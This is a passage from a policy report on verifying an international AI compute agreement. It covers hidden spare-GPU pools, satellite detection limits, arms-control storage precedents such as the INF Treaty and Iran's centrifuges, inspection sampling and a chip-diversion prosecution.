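The cluster would also need engineers and technicians. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a job on 10,000 GPUs would stop about five times a day. Staff at the secret site would have to replace failed hardware, which would use up more spares, and any of them could report the site.

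### How long activation would take

The best-documented fast build is Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis. According to NVIDIA (2024), xAI and NVIDIA built the facility and its 100,000-GPU cluster in 122 days, whereas systems of that size typically take many months to years. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, but NVIDIA does not say how many of the GPUs were in use by then. The announcement was an advertisement for NVIDIA's networking equipment.

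Large cloud companies are also putting new GPUs into use faster. Microsoft told investors in 2025 that it had cut the time from a GPU's delivery to its use by nearly 20%. In a later call, transcribed by Stock Alarm, it said it had cut that time by nearly 50% over a fiscal year in its largest regions. Microsoft didn't give the time in days in either statement.

The next table estimates how long it would take to activate a pool of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Only the times for complete racks are based on a documented build. The others are guesses about the extra work.

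| What is in storage | What is missing besides a site | If a site with power and cooling is ready | If there is no site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete racks | Links between racks, software, testing | 2 to 4 weeks | 4 months to over a year |
| Complete nodes | Also racks and power distribution | 1 to 2 months | 4 months to over a year |
| Loose boards | Also host servers | 3 to 6 months | 6 months to over a year |

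Whether the spares are boards or racks matters most when the party already has a site ready. If it has to build one, construction would take long enough for it to obtain most of the missing equipment. A small pool could be ready sooner because it could go into an existing building with enough power. Secrecy would slow all of this work, a delay xAI and NVIDIA did not face because they built Colossus openly.

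A party could activate loose boards faster, within days, if it already had compatible servers with empty slots where a technician could install them. Inspectors would therefore want to know about these servers as well as boxed accelerators.

### Secret use and a reserve for later

A party could start using its hidden chips while the agreement was in force, or keep them in storage until it withdrew. The size of the pool affects these two dangers differently.

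A pool of 10,000 spare chips is large enough to matter if used secretly. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of AI computing power as thousands of chips running for several months, and even the 0.4% pool would qualify. Some prohibited work needs far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret research program would also need to test its results at scale, which it could do with a pool of thousands of chips.

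A hidden pool might also be used together with declared machines. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a covert 5% of a developer's computing power could matter more than its size suggests, because the monitored 95% could do permitted work that contributes to prohibited training. It adds that existing verification proposals would make this somewhat harder.

A reserve of 10,000 chips would usually add little, because a party that left the agreement could also use its declared fleet for whatever it liked. A declared fleet of one million H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 operations in 42 minutes, and waiting weeks to add another 1% to it would make almost no difference.

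A small reserve of undeclared chips would matter to a party that expected to lose its declared ones. Rivals would know from the declarations where the declared chips were, and the draft treaty allows its members to disrupt a violator's AI development if necessary. Hidden chips could survive an attack on the declared sites. They would also matter to a party that had few declared chips.

Staged stock would be more useful as a reserve. Adding 250,000 H100-equivalents to a fleet of one million would increase it by a quarter, and complete racks are the quickest to activate. The draft treaty would let a party hold such a stock openly, so other governments might need to worry even about a registered reserve.

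*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers the counterargument that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile because they are expensive and age quickly. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.3 each year, and computing power per watt by a factor of 1.6. At that rate, a chip stored for five years would use about ten times as much electricity as a new one for the same work.

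This is a good reason not to hoard chips in today's market, but it would be weaker under an agreement that also slowed chip development, because a stored chip would keep most of its value if nobody could buy a better one. Amazon's receipts also show that a large buyer can accumulate tens of thousands of current accelerators within a month or two.

### Detection limits

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can use cooling equipment to reliably detect running data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The next table combines the paper's descriptions of smaller and larger sites with the calculation of training time.

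| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Outward signs | Time to pass 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant, hard to conceal | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | 293 days |

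Even a site with no distinctive outward signs could therefore break the treaty's cap within a year. To enforce a cap of 10^24 operations, inspectors must find sites about a hundred times smaller than the ones satellites can reliably detect.

The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain because it rests on one test, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest it missed used 3.2 megawatts, so the test did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The 6-megawatt cluster that Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide is in that range. *How to Catch a GPU* says that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research can.

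Finding a data center is also harder than recognizing one in an image. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. The smallest site that a search starting from public sources can find in practice may be closer to 100,000 H100-equivalents than to 10,000.

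Electricity records could narrow the search. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. It cites 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and a site near 0.1 megawatts would also resemble millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers.

A party that tried to hide its cluster would be harder to catch. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could not rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Splitting a pool among sites would make each site less visible but the pool somewhat less efficient. Scher and Thiergart consider the case of a state combining 20 clusters of 5,000 chips each. They argue that a government determined to violate an agreement could afford this even if it cost 30% more than using a single site.

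More efficient chips will also weaken the satellite limit. If computing power per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, a 10-megawatt site will hold about 26,000 H100-equivalents in two years instead of 10,000.

None of these methods would detect the pool in storage, where 55 GB300 racks would take up only about 220 square meters. Inspectors would have to find it through inventory records, informants or visits.

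### How a pool could pass as ordinary stock

An inspectorate would have to consider several ways spares could mask extra capacity. The simplest is for the operator to hold more spares than its failures justify, for example by stocking enough to swap whole servers when it actually repairs single accelerators. In a fleet of one million chips, the operator could register every chip and still have about 56,000 that it could later move without affecting its normal work.

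Overstating failures could have the same effect more gradually. An operator with one million accelerators that reported an annual failure rate of 10% instead of 9% could keep 10,000 undeclared, enough for the 1% pool, in a year. A difference that small would not look suspicious, because published failure rates vary by a factor of ten. Requiring the operator to hand over every failed chip would expose the discrepancy, which is the purpose of the draft treaty's rule on broken chips.

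Chips might also go undeclared because a third party holds them. An operator might leave out chips that are at a repair contractor, and the contractor might leave them out because they belong to the operator. If the two are in different countries, each government could honestly believe that the other had declared the chips. The omission could start as a mistake and continue because someone benefited from it.

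Owners could also split their stock into lots below the reporting threshold. The draft treaty forbids this if the purpose is to avoid monitoring, but purpose is hard to prove. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) acknowledges that someone holding one small lot could deny doing anything prohibited. It calculates that the memory limit it added to the threshold would nearly double the cost of secret training on scattered hardware and multiply the number of sites needed by five. MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians to visit each one, so somebody would probably report it.

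*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that declared data centers might also hold unreported chips, in an ordinary server room or in an area that supposedly contains none, and that staff might move them during an inspection. Cold spares suit these scenarios because they are portable and the data center has good reason to keep some nearby.

### Whether other routes would be easier

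A government that wanted hidden computing power might get it from sources other than spares. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that roughly one million chips may have no traceable owner, a hundred times the 1% pool. Before inspectors had a reliable list, the government could hide some of those chips or leave a whole data center off its declaration.

It could also misreport what its declared machines were doing. Secretly using 1% of the working time of one million chips would provide as much computation as a hidden pool of 10,000, without moving any hardware. Monitoring at the site should make this difficult, but a hidden pool would also be difficult to run because it would need its own power and cooling.

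One advantage of spares over these routes is that they have an innocent explanation. If inspectors found undeclared crates of chips, the owner could say they were replacement parts that a clerk had missed, whereas the owner of an undeclared data center found in operation would have little defense. Even if the omission broke the rules, other governments would find it hard to agree on a severe response.

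Operators would also have a legitimate reason to receive new spares for as long as the agreement lasted. A fleet of one million chips with a 9% annual failure rate needs 90,000 replacements a year. By contrast, a hoard from before the agreement would shrink as chips failed, and tracking from the factory should stop most new chips from joining it.

The objection is therefore strongest at the start of an agreement, when untraced chips and staged racks would far outnumber spares. Diverted replacement chips become more important once the initial count is complete and factory tracking works. A party could describe these chips as spares while they remained in storage, but not after it had connected 10,000 of them at an undeclared site and started a training run.

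## How arms control has counted weapons and equipment in storage

Arms control negotiators have had to account for stored weapons since the 1980s. A missile in a depot can't be fired until a crew loads it into a launcher, just as a boxed chip can't be used until a technician installs it. A treaty that counted only weapons ready for use would let each side keep an uncounted reserve, so several agreements required parties to declare stored items too.

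The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the closest precedent for spare chips. Iran had to keep thousands of surplus centrifuges in monitored storage and could take them out only to replace broken ones. The arrangement worked for about five years. When Iran cut back monitoring, inspectors could still count the centrifuges in use but lost track of the rest.

### Spare missiles

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each side declared how many of these missiles it had, where they were and whether they were deployed.

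| Country | Deployed missiles | Non-deployed missiles | Share non-deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 429 | 430 | 50% |
| Soviet Union | 857 | 895 | 51% |

The INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union covered missiles in storage as well as deployed ones. If it had covered only deployed missiles, more than 1,300 would have been left in storage. Inspectors checked each country's list of missiles within 90 days of the treaty taking effect in June 1988, and by June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. A total ban is easier to verify than a limit, because any missile found afterward is a violation. An agreement that let operators keep spare chips would not have that advantage.

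The lists left out some SS-23s, a Soviet missile type that the treaty banned. East Germany revealed in 1990 that it had some, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. The Soviet Union had supplied the missiles before it signed the treaty and maintained that it no longer owned them. Chips at a repair contractor could go undeclared in the same way.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), in force from 1994 to 2009, let both countries keep long-range missiles, so it had to treat spares as a permanent stock. It capped the spares that would be hardest to watch, at 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers and 110 non-deployed mobile launchers. Satellites can watch a silo, but a crew could reload a truck-mounted launcher at a hidden location. START I also banned systems for rapid reloading.

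New START, its successor from 2011 to February 2026, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Empty silos and mobile launchers waiting for a missile counted toward the 800. The treaty did not limit spare missiles, which add little to an arsenal that has no spare launchers to fire them.

Each side still had to report its spare missiles. Every missile had a unique identifier, and each side could keep spares only at facilities it had declared. The sides exchanged full data twice a year and, in between, notified each other when a missile moved or changed status, usually within five days. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, including up to eight at places that held only non-deployed items.

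In September 2022 the United States declared 659 deployed missiles and bombers out of a total of 800 deployed and non-deployed items, and Russia declared 540 out of 759. Non-deployed items therefore made up 18% of the American total and 29% of the Russian total.

The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and ended its data exchanges, and the United States later withheld notifications. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Each country can still watch the other's silos and submarine bases by satellite, but satellites cannot show the serial numbers of missiles in a depot, so knowledge of spare missiles has probably become outdated faster than knowledge of deployed ones.

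*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failures in the verification systems of these three treaties. But those systems were rarely tested, because there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations. The missiles in Eastern Europe also show that a declaration could omit a whole group of missiles without inspectors noticing.

Applied to chips, New START's approach would limit powered server slots and require spares to be registered, without capping them. The limit on launchers worked because a silo takes years to build and satellites can see it. Server slots can be built quickly and out of satellites' view, although the power and cooling for thousands of them may be slow to build and visible from above.

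### Tanks in designated storage sites

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990, covered far more numerous equipment. Each alliance could have up to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with no more than 16,500 in active units. The other 3,500 had to be in "designated permanent storage sites". Similar rules applied to artillery and armored combat vehicles.

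Article X of the treaty required these storage sites to have a continuous fence at least 1.5 meters high, with no more than three gates, and did not allow them to contain a firing range or training area. Each country declared the coordinates of its sites and what each one held.

Equipment stored outside a declared store counted as active. The same default would suit chips, because an operator could no longer gain anything by labeling them as spares or as racks awaiting installation. Both would count against its limit unless they were in a declared store. The rule would not stop a party from hiding chips.

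A country had to give 42 days' notice before removing equipment from a storage site, and normally had to return it within another 42 days. For maintenance and repair, it could remove 10% of the site's holdings in each category, or ten items if that was fewer, without notice. The draft AI treaty's 14-day notice rule has no exception for routine repairs, but a ten-item limit would be too low for chips, because a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with a 9% annual failure rate needs about 25 replacements a day.

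The treaty's main storage problem arose before it took effect, when the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armored vehicles east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. After protests, it promised to destroy or convert about 14,500 pieces of equipment there. If an AI agreement left out some countries, its members would have the same reason to move chips to those countries, and chips are much easier to ship than tanks. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

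### Iran's stored centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Centrifuges resemble AI chips in that they work in large linked groups, called cascades, they break down regularly, and the same machine can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose.

The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) required Iran to cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. Of the 6,104, all of them first-generation IR-1s, 5,060 would enrich uranium at Natanz and 1,044 would stay at Fordow, where the deal banned enrichment.

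The JCPOA's *Annex I* let Iran keep the roughly 13,000 centrifuges it removed, but required it to store them in one hall at Natanz under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The next table lists the main rules, with an inference in the right-hand column about what they might look like for chips.

| Rule for centrifuges | Possible rule for chips |
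|---|---|
| Surplus machines stay in one monitored hall | Cold spares stay in a declared, monitored store |
| A stored IR-1 may leave only to replace a failed one, one for one | A spare may leave only in exchange for a failed chip of the same type |
| The IAEA confirms the failure before Iran removes the machine | Inspectors confirm the failure, or check a sample of failures |
| Iran makes no new IR-1s until the store falls to 500 | An operator receives no new spares until its store falls to an agreed level |
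| The IAEA counts and numbers key parts | Inspectors record serial numbers from the factory onward |

Once the number of IR-1 centrifuges in storage fell to 500, Iran could make new ones only as fast as old ones failed, and could never store more than 500. This cap was about 10% of the number enriching uranium, which is close to the top of the range that reliability models support for spare chips in a cluster.

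The rules also covered parts and supporting equipment. The hall held the pipework, vacuum pumps and electrical equipment that Iran would need to rebuild its cascades. The IAEA was to monitor this store for 15 years. It would also track rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin) and bellows (the flexible joints in some rotors) for 20 years, and Iran had to declare the machines that made these parts. An agreement on chips could similarly cover empty servers and network switches.

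### Whether the replacement rule worked

Inspectors began with a full count. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (January 2016) confirmed that the surplus centrifuges were in the hall and that Iran had provided an inventory of rotor tubes and bellows for inspectors to count and number.

The IAEA then tracked small movements of equipment. In September, its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) accounted for two rotors that Iran had taken out of storage for tests. Two years later, its *Vérification et contrôle en République islamique d’Iran* (2018) accounted for all 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow, with 1,020 in cascades, six in test positions and 18 in storage.

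These two reports from September 2016 and August 2018, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), show how many stored centrifuges Iran used as replacements at Natanz. The annual rates below assume that each report covers three months.

| Date of report | Centrifuges taken from storage | Annual rate, as a share of 5,060 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 96 | 7.6% |
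| August 2018 | 34 | 2.7% |
| September 2020 | 104 | 8.2% |

These rates are similar to those for accelerators, so the one-for-one rule has already covered equipment that fails about as often. They also varied by a factor of three at a single plant, which suggests that inspectors should not draw strong conclusions from one unusual quarter.

Iran had far more spares than it needed. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* reports that Iran had more than 18,000 IR-1s installed in late 2013, so about 12,000 would have gone into storage. At the average of the three rates, those spares would have lasted nearly 40 years. Under the JCPOA, nobody had to decide how large a reserve was reasonable, because its size mattered little as long as inspectors could see everything that left it. A similar rule for chips would avoid much of the argument over spare ratios.

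The drawback of storing the surplus machines instead of destroying them was that Iran could reinstall them if the deal collapsed.

### How inspectors lost track

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later. In September 2020, Iran was exceeding its limits on enrichment, but all the stored centrifuges were still under the continuous monitoring meant to support those limits.

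In February 2021 Iran stopped implementing the deal altogether. It agreed to leave the IAEA's cameras running but kept the recordings. This was meant to preserve "continuity of knowledge", the inspectors' term for an unbroken record of the items they have verified, similar to a chain of custody. If Iran later handed over the recordings, inspectors could fill the gap in their record.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) reports that this arrangement weakened after the formal agreement ended on June 24, 2021, because the IAEA could no longer service its equipment or replace the storage media. An unserviced camera may stop recording without the inspectors knowing.

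There was another gap at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. According to The Jerusalem Post, what Iran called Israeli sabotage destroyed one camera there and badly damaged another, and Iran then removed all four. Inspectors installed new cameras in December, but Iran soon set up a second workshop at Isfahan and moved the Karaj machines to Natanz. The International Crisis Group reports that those machines remained under IAEA seal. Cameras were running at Isfahan, but Iran held the recordings, and the agency could not confirm whether production had begun.

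In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove all the monitoring equipment it had installed for the deal, including 27 cameras. This left nobody monitoring the centrifuge store or withdrawals from it. New cameras went up at the Isfahan workshops about 11 months later, but they could not show what had happened in between. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) concluded that inspectors would need a new baseline and could not rule out that Iran had made significantly more centrifuges than they had observed.

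Recounting the machines in the hall would not have solved this, because Iran could have replaced some of them with newly made ones. Checking serial numbers would expose such a swap, but it would not detect machines that Iran had built during the gap and kept elsewhere.

Inspectors could still count installed centrifuges because they continued to visit the enrichment plants. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors last verified enrichment capacity in May and June 2025, but had not been able to verify centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021. In mid-2025 the three plants had more than 20,000 centrifuges, slightly more than before the nuclear deal, and some were newer, more powerful models. The agency considered the lost record of production and inventory impossible to restore.

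An inspector can count working machines on any visit without earlier records. To know the total stock, including items in storage, the inspector needs a continuous record. A gap of a few months can make that record useless, and the same would be true of chips.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and inspectors have not returned to them since. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency cannot provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges.

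A declaration is of little use until someone has visited the site. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November 2026 in which the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

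### What carries over to chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that verifying an AI agreement is like verifying nuclear arms control in important ways. Both involve nationwide inventories of items with civilian uses, and both require inspectors to protect secrets and catch well-funded cheats. The paper concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI agreement would be no harder than the verification nuclear inspectors have already done.

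That conclusion assumes verification through mechanisms built into the chips, which do not work while a chip is in a box. The fences, cameras and serial numbers used in the older agreements are better precedents for stored chips, though they would be harder to apply to chips for several reasons.

The largest difference between AI chips and Iran's centrifuges is in their numbers. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a thousand times the number of centrifuges Iran had installed before the deal. Amazon alone may receive three or four times as many GPUs in a month as Iran had centrifuges installed. Iran replaced about six centrifuges a week at Natanz, few enough for inspectors to confirm each failure. At a 9% annual failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need about 170 replacements a week. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation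 at the end of 2025 would need about 28,000 a week, if each is counted as one chip.

Costs would rise too, though not in proportion to the number of items. In 2016 the IAEA estimated that verifying the Iran deal would cost €9.2 million a year, or about €480 for each centrifuge Iran had installed before the deal. At that price, monitoring 20 million chips would cost nearly €10 billion a year. The real figure should be far lower, because the IAEA's estimate also covered uranium and heavy water, and because one seal could cover a rack of 72 GPUs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to those of nuclear safeguards or lower, but this assumes rules limited to AI development in data centers. Covering hundreds of repair depots as well would add to the cost.

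Private ownership does not rule out inspecting spare chips. Companies run many of the world's nuclear power plants and accept inspections and material accounting. Storing the chips in one place would be harder than it was for Iran's centrifuges, which belonged to one state program that could move them all into one hall. Spare chips belong to competing operators, vendors and repair contractors, who would not want to share a warehouse and need parts near their customers.

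The small size of AI chips matters because a failure to count them would be harder to make up for with other checks than it was under the older agreements. A hidden missile is of little use without a launcher, and a hidden centrifuge needs uranium, which inspectors track separately. An accelerator module can be carried by hand and needs only servers, networking and electricity, which are ordinary commercial goods.

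Monitoring at chip factories would limit how many new AI chips most countries could obtain after expelling their inspectors, because they import their chips from a few large factories abroad. Inspectors had no similar check on Iran, which made centrifuge parts in its own workshops and so could expand its stock once the cameras were gone. This monitoring would not help with a country such as China that makes its own chips.

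Chips also age faster than missiles and centrifuges, which can remain useful for decades. Amazon expects an accelerator to last five or six years. Rapid turnover means more deliveries and disposals to check, but a gap in the records would matter less each year as the missing chips failed or became obsolete, at least while newer chips kept improving.

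## How inspectors could check stored chips, and what export-control cases show

Inspectors could check a declared store of chips fairly cheaply by testing a random sample, as long as they tested the hardware and didn't just read its labels. In a US smuggling case from 2026, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled warehouses with fake servers with serial number stickers on them. Even a thorough inspection of a declared store would miss chips that the owner keeps somewhere else.

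### Why power meters and workload checks miss stored chips

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements deals with machines that are running. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes placing taps on the network cables of AI servers. The taps record the traffic and give inspectors a hash, a short code that commits the operator to the record without revealing its contents. Inspectors later pick parts of the record at random, and the operator must submit them to a secure computer that checks what work the servers did.

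An accelerator in a crate sends no traffic, so it doesn't appear in these records. It also draws no power, so a warehouse's meter gives the same reading whether the crates hold real chips, fakes or nothing. The meter can only show that nobody is running the chips there, because ten thousand H100s need at least 10 megawatts when running, far more than a warehouse uses for lighting and heating.

A boxed chip cannot respond to remote location checks either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that such checks could satisfy the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location verification on exported AI chips. The bill passed a House committee in March 2026.

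### What inspectors would do at a declared store

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how inspectors could check chip stores with methods adapted from nuclear inspections. This is meant to show that such checks are possible, not to propose a policy.

Its hypothetical agreement would allow data center chips only in factories, data centers, storage facilities and sites that destroy old chips. Owners could move chips between these places within a time limit, and would report the location and unique identifier of every chip. Storing spares in an undeclared warehouse would be a violation even if the owner had a good reason for keeping spares.

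If inspectors at a declared store asked to see a chip that the owner could not produce, the owner could claim to have shipped it the day before. The paper therefore suggests a minimum holding period between a chip's arrival and departure, so that recently received chips must still be in the building.

A holding period would force repair depots to stock more spares. A depot that supports 20,000 accelerators, with a 9% annual failure rate and weekly restocking, needs about 49 spares. If every new part had to stay for 14 days before it could leave, the depot would need about 130. To avoid this, inspectors could exempt parts that go straight to a declared cluster, where they can count them.

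Inspectors would also compare the storage building with its declared layout to confirm that it is not being used as a data center. Spare chips need shelves and a loading dock, not a large power supply or cooling plant, so inspectors would ask for an explanation if they found either.

The last step is a search for undeclared chips. Inspectors would count the chips in each room, check some of their identifiers against the declaration and search areas that supposedly contain no chips. Other inspectors would stand at the exits to stop staff from moving chips out of rooms not yet searched.

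These checks work better at short notice, which leaves little time to stage a warehouse. In countries that have accepted the IAEA's stronger inspection rules, nuclear inspectors can enter parts of declared sites with two hours' warning, compared with 24 hours under the older rules.

Between visits, inspectors could rely on seals and cameras. An intact seal with the right number indicates that nobody has opened the crate since the last check. The IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, so checking them is routine work for an inspectorate. Tom's Hardware reports that some smugglers removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, which is a reason to seal the server as well as its crate.

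Cankaya considers seals and cameras useful but doubts that they will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future. A government might learn to copy a seal or feed false video to a camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests placing each camera in view of another and adding laser scanners that detect movement across a boundary around the guarded items. These scanners are better suited to a store, where most crates should stay still for weeks, than to a busy server hall.

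### Serial numbers and paper records

The same study describes how US officials or private auditors could inspect exported chips. Before a visit, the company would send its export license, an inventory with serial numbers, a floor plan, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who would meet the inspectors. The inspectors would compare these with export filings and carriers' tracking data. On site, they would check a random sample of serial numbers, test whether the equipment works, and check the labels for signs of tampering.

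The study rates on-site inspections as highly effective and paper checks alone as having low effectiveness, because companies can forge documents. Inspections still depend on documents, since inspectors need a reliable list of what should be in the building. The Commerce Department's own records are a poor substitute for that list because they show how many chips a buyer has received over the years, not how many it still has.

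Serial numbers can also be forged. Modern AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key that can prove their identity, but only when they have power. The study therefore recommends screening chips by serial number first, then confirming their identity with the key. For cold spares, inspectors would have to unbox a few units and switch them on. This is feasible for a single server, but a GB300 rack draws about 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so inspectors would probably have to send part of it to a data center.

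### How many units to test

Suppose a store is supposed to contain 10,000 sealed units and a share m of them is missing. If inspectors check n units at random, the probability that they find at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − m)^n.

With 5% missing, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding a gap. With 1% missing, it takes about 300.

| Units missing from a store of 10,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
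|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 59 |
| 100 (1%) | About 300 |
| 10 (0.1%) | About 2,600 |

The last figure is lower than the formula gives because inspectors would not check the same unit twice, which matters once the sample is a large part of the store.

If 1% of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 59 has only a 45% chance of finding a gap. Four visits a year, with a fresh sample each time, raise that chance to 91%, assuming the owner cannot refill the store before each visit.

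Inspectors need a larger sample when a smaller share of the chips is missing, but the size of the store hardly matters unless the store is small. In a depot with 100 units and five missing, they would need to check 45 units. Checking 100 such depots separately to the same standard would take 4,500 checks. If inspectors cared only about the total across all the depots, 59 checks would still be enough, though they would have to visit about 45 depots.

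*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* applies a similar formula to the whole world. It assumes that there are 2.5 billion chips, far more than exist, and that a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year if the violation used 10,000 chips, or 58,000 a year if it used 100,000. If the total were instead the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, counting each as one chip, inspectors would have the same chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 by examining about 4,600 a year.

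Even if only 0.5% of the entries in an honest operator's inventory had the wrong serial number or shelf, a sample of 300 would turn up at least one mismatch 78% of the time. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon lose inspectors the operators' cooperation, but accepting every excuse would deter nobody. Cankaya recommends that the parties agree in advance on a procedure for investigating anomalies until they can attribute each one to error or malice. For a missing spare, the first step could be to give the operator a few days to produce it.

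Sampling covers only the declared stock. If an owner declares 10,000 spare chips and hides another 10,000 elsewhere, inspectors can check every declared chip and find nothing wrong.

In Iraq, the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons program. The agency has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, in three of them mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. Inspectors looking for hidden chips would similarly need production and sales records, informants and the right to visit suspicious buildings.

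### Releasing a spare only when a failed part comes back

A one-for-one exchange rule, like the one for Iran's stored centrifuges, would let inspectors check how an operator uses its spares, as well as how many it has. For chips, the operator would report a failure, give the serial number of the failed part and take a spare of the same type out of the sealed store. It would then have a fixed time to put the failed part under seal. The accounts should always balance:

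units under seal + exchanges still open = opening stock + deliveries − units destroyed under supervision.

Units under seal include working spares and failed parts. If someone diverts a spare, no failed part comes back, so the exchange stays open past its deadline.

Repairs would stay fast if the operator could take a spare out of storage before returning the failed part. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with a 9% annual failure rate needs about 25 replacements a day. If failed parts were due within a week, around 170 exchanges would be open at any time, which would limit how many chips the operator could divert before missing a deadline.

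This rule would work whether or not the returned part had failed. An operator that handed in a working chip would gain nothing, because the chip would then be under seal. The rule is weaker when a part is completely dead, because inspectors cannot use its key to confirm its identity. An operator could put a false serial number on a piece of scrap, hand that in and keep the working chip. Inspectors could guard against this by watching a random sample of removals from the cluster.

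*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* contains the closest published proposal, a random return request. US officials would name a chip by serial number, and its owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby embassy, consulate or trade office. Officials would check the chip and send it back. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from another country in time. To limit disruption, the government could keep a reserve of chips to lend to owners while theirs were away. An owner would not need a loan for a cold spare, since no computing job depends on it.

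The study argues that operators could cope because they already swap failed chips. It cites a replacement rate of 0.45% a year on the Delta supercomputer, a twentieth of the 9% used in the central estimate for repair stock. Delta has 1,056 GPUs, so that rate reflects about five replacements a year and is weak evidence for other clusters. If the Delta rate held for a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 30-day repair time would require about 50 cold spares instead of 800.

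This uncertainty makes it difficult to set a single cap on the spare ratio. At Delta's rate, a 1% cap would allow enough spares to last more than two years, but at a 9% failure rate, a site with only 1,000 accelerators could need 1.4%. It would be better to base each operator's cap on its record of verified exchanges, for example by allowing enough spares for 60 days plus a margin. Operators would then have a reason to report failures accurately, because replacements would count toward the record only if the failed parts were returned.

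A cap on spares should not apply to staged racks. Inspectors could instead seal any rack that missed its planned installation date.

### The Super Micro case: fake servers in a rented warehouse

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed they were for its own use. It also alleges that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

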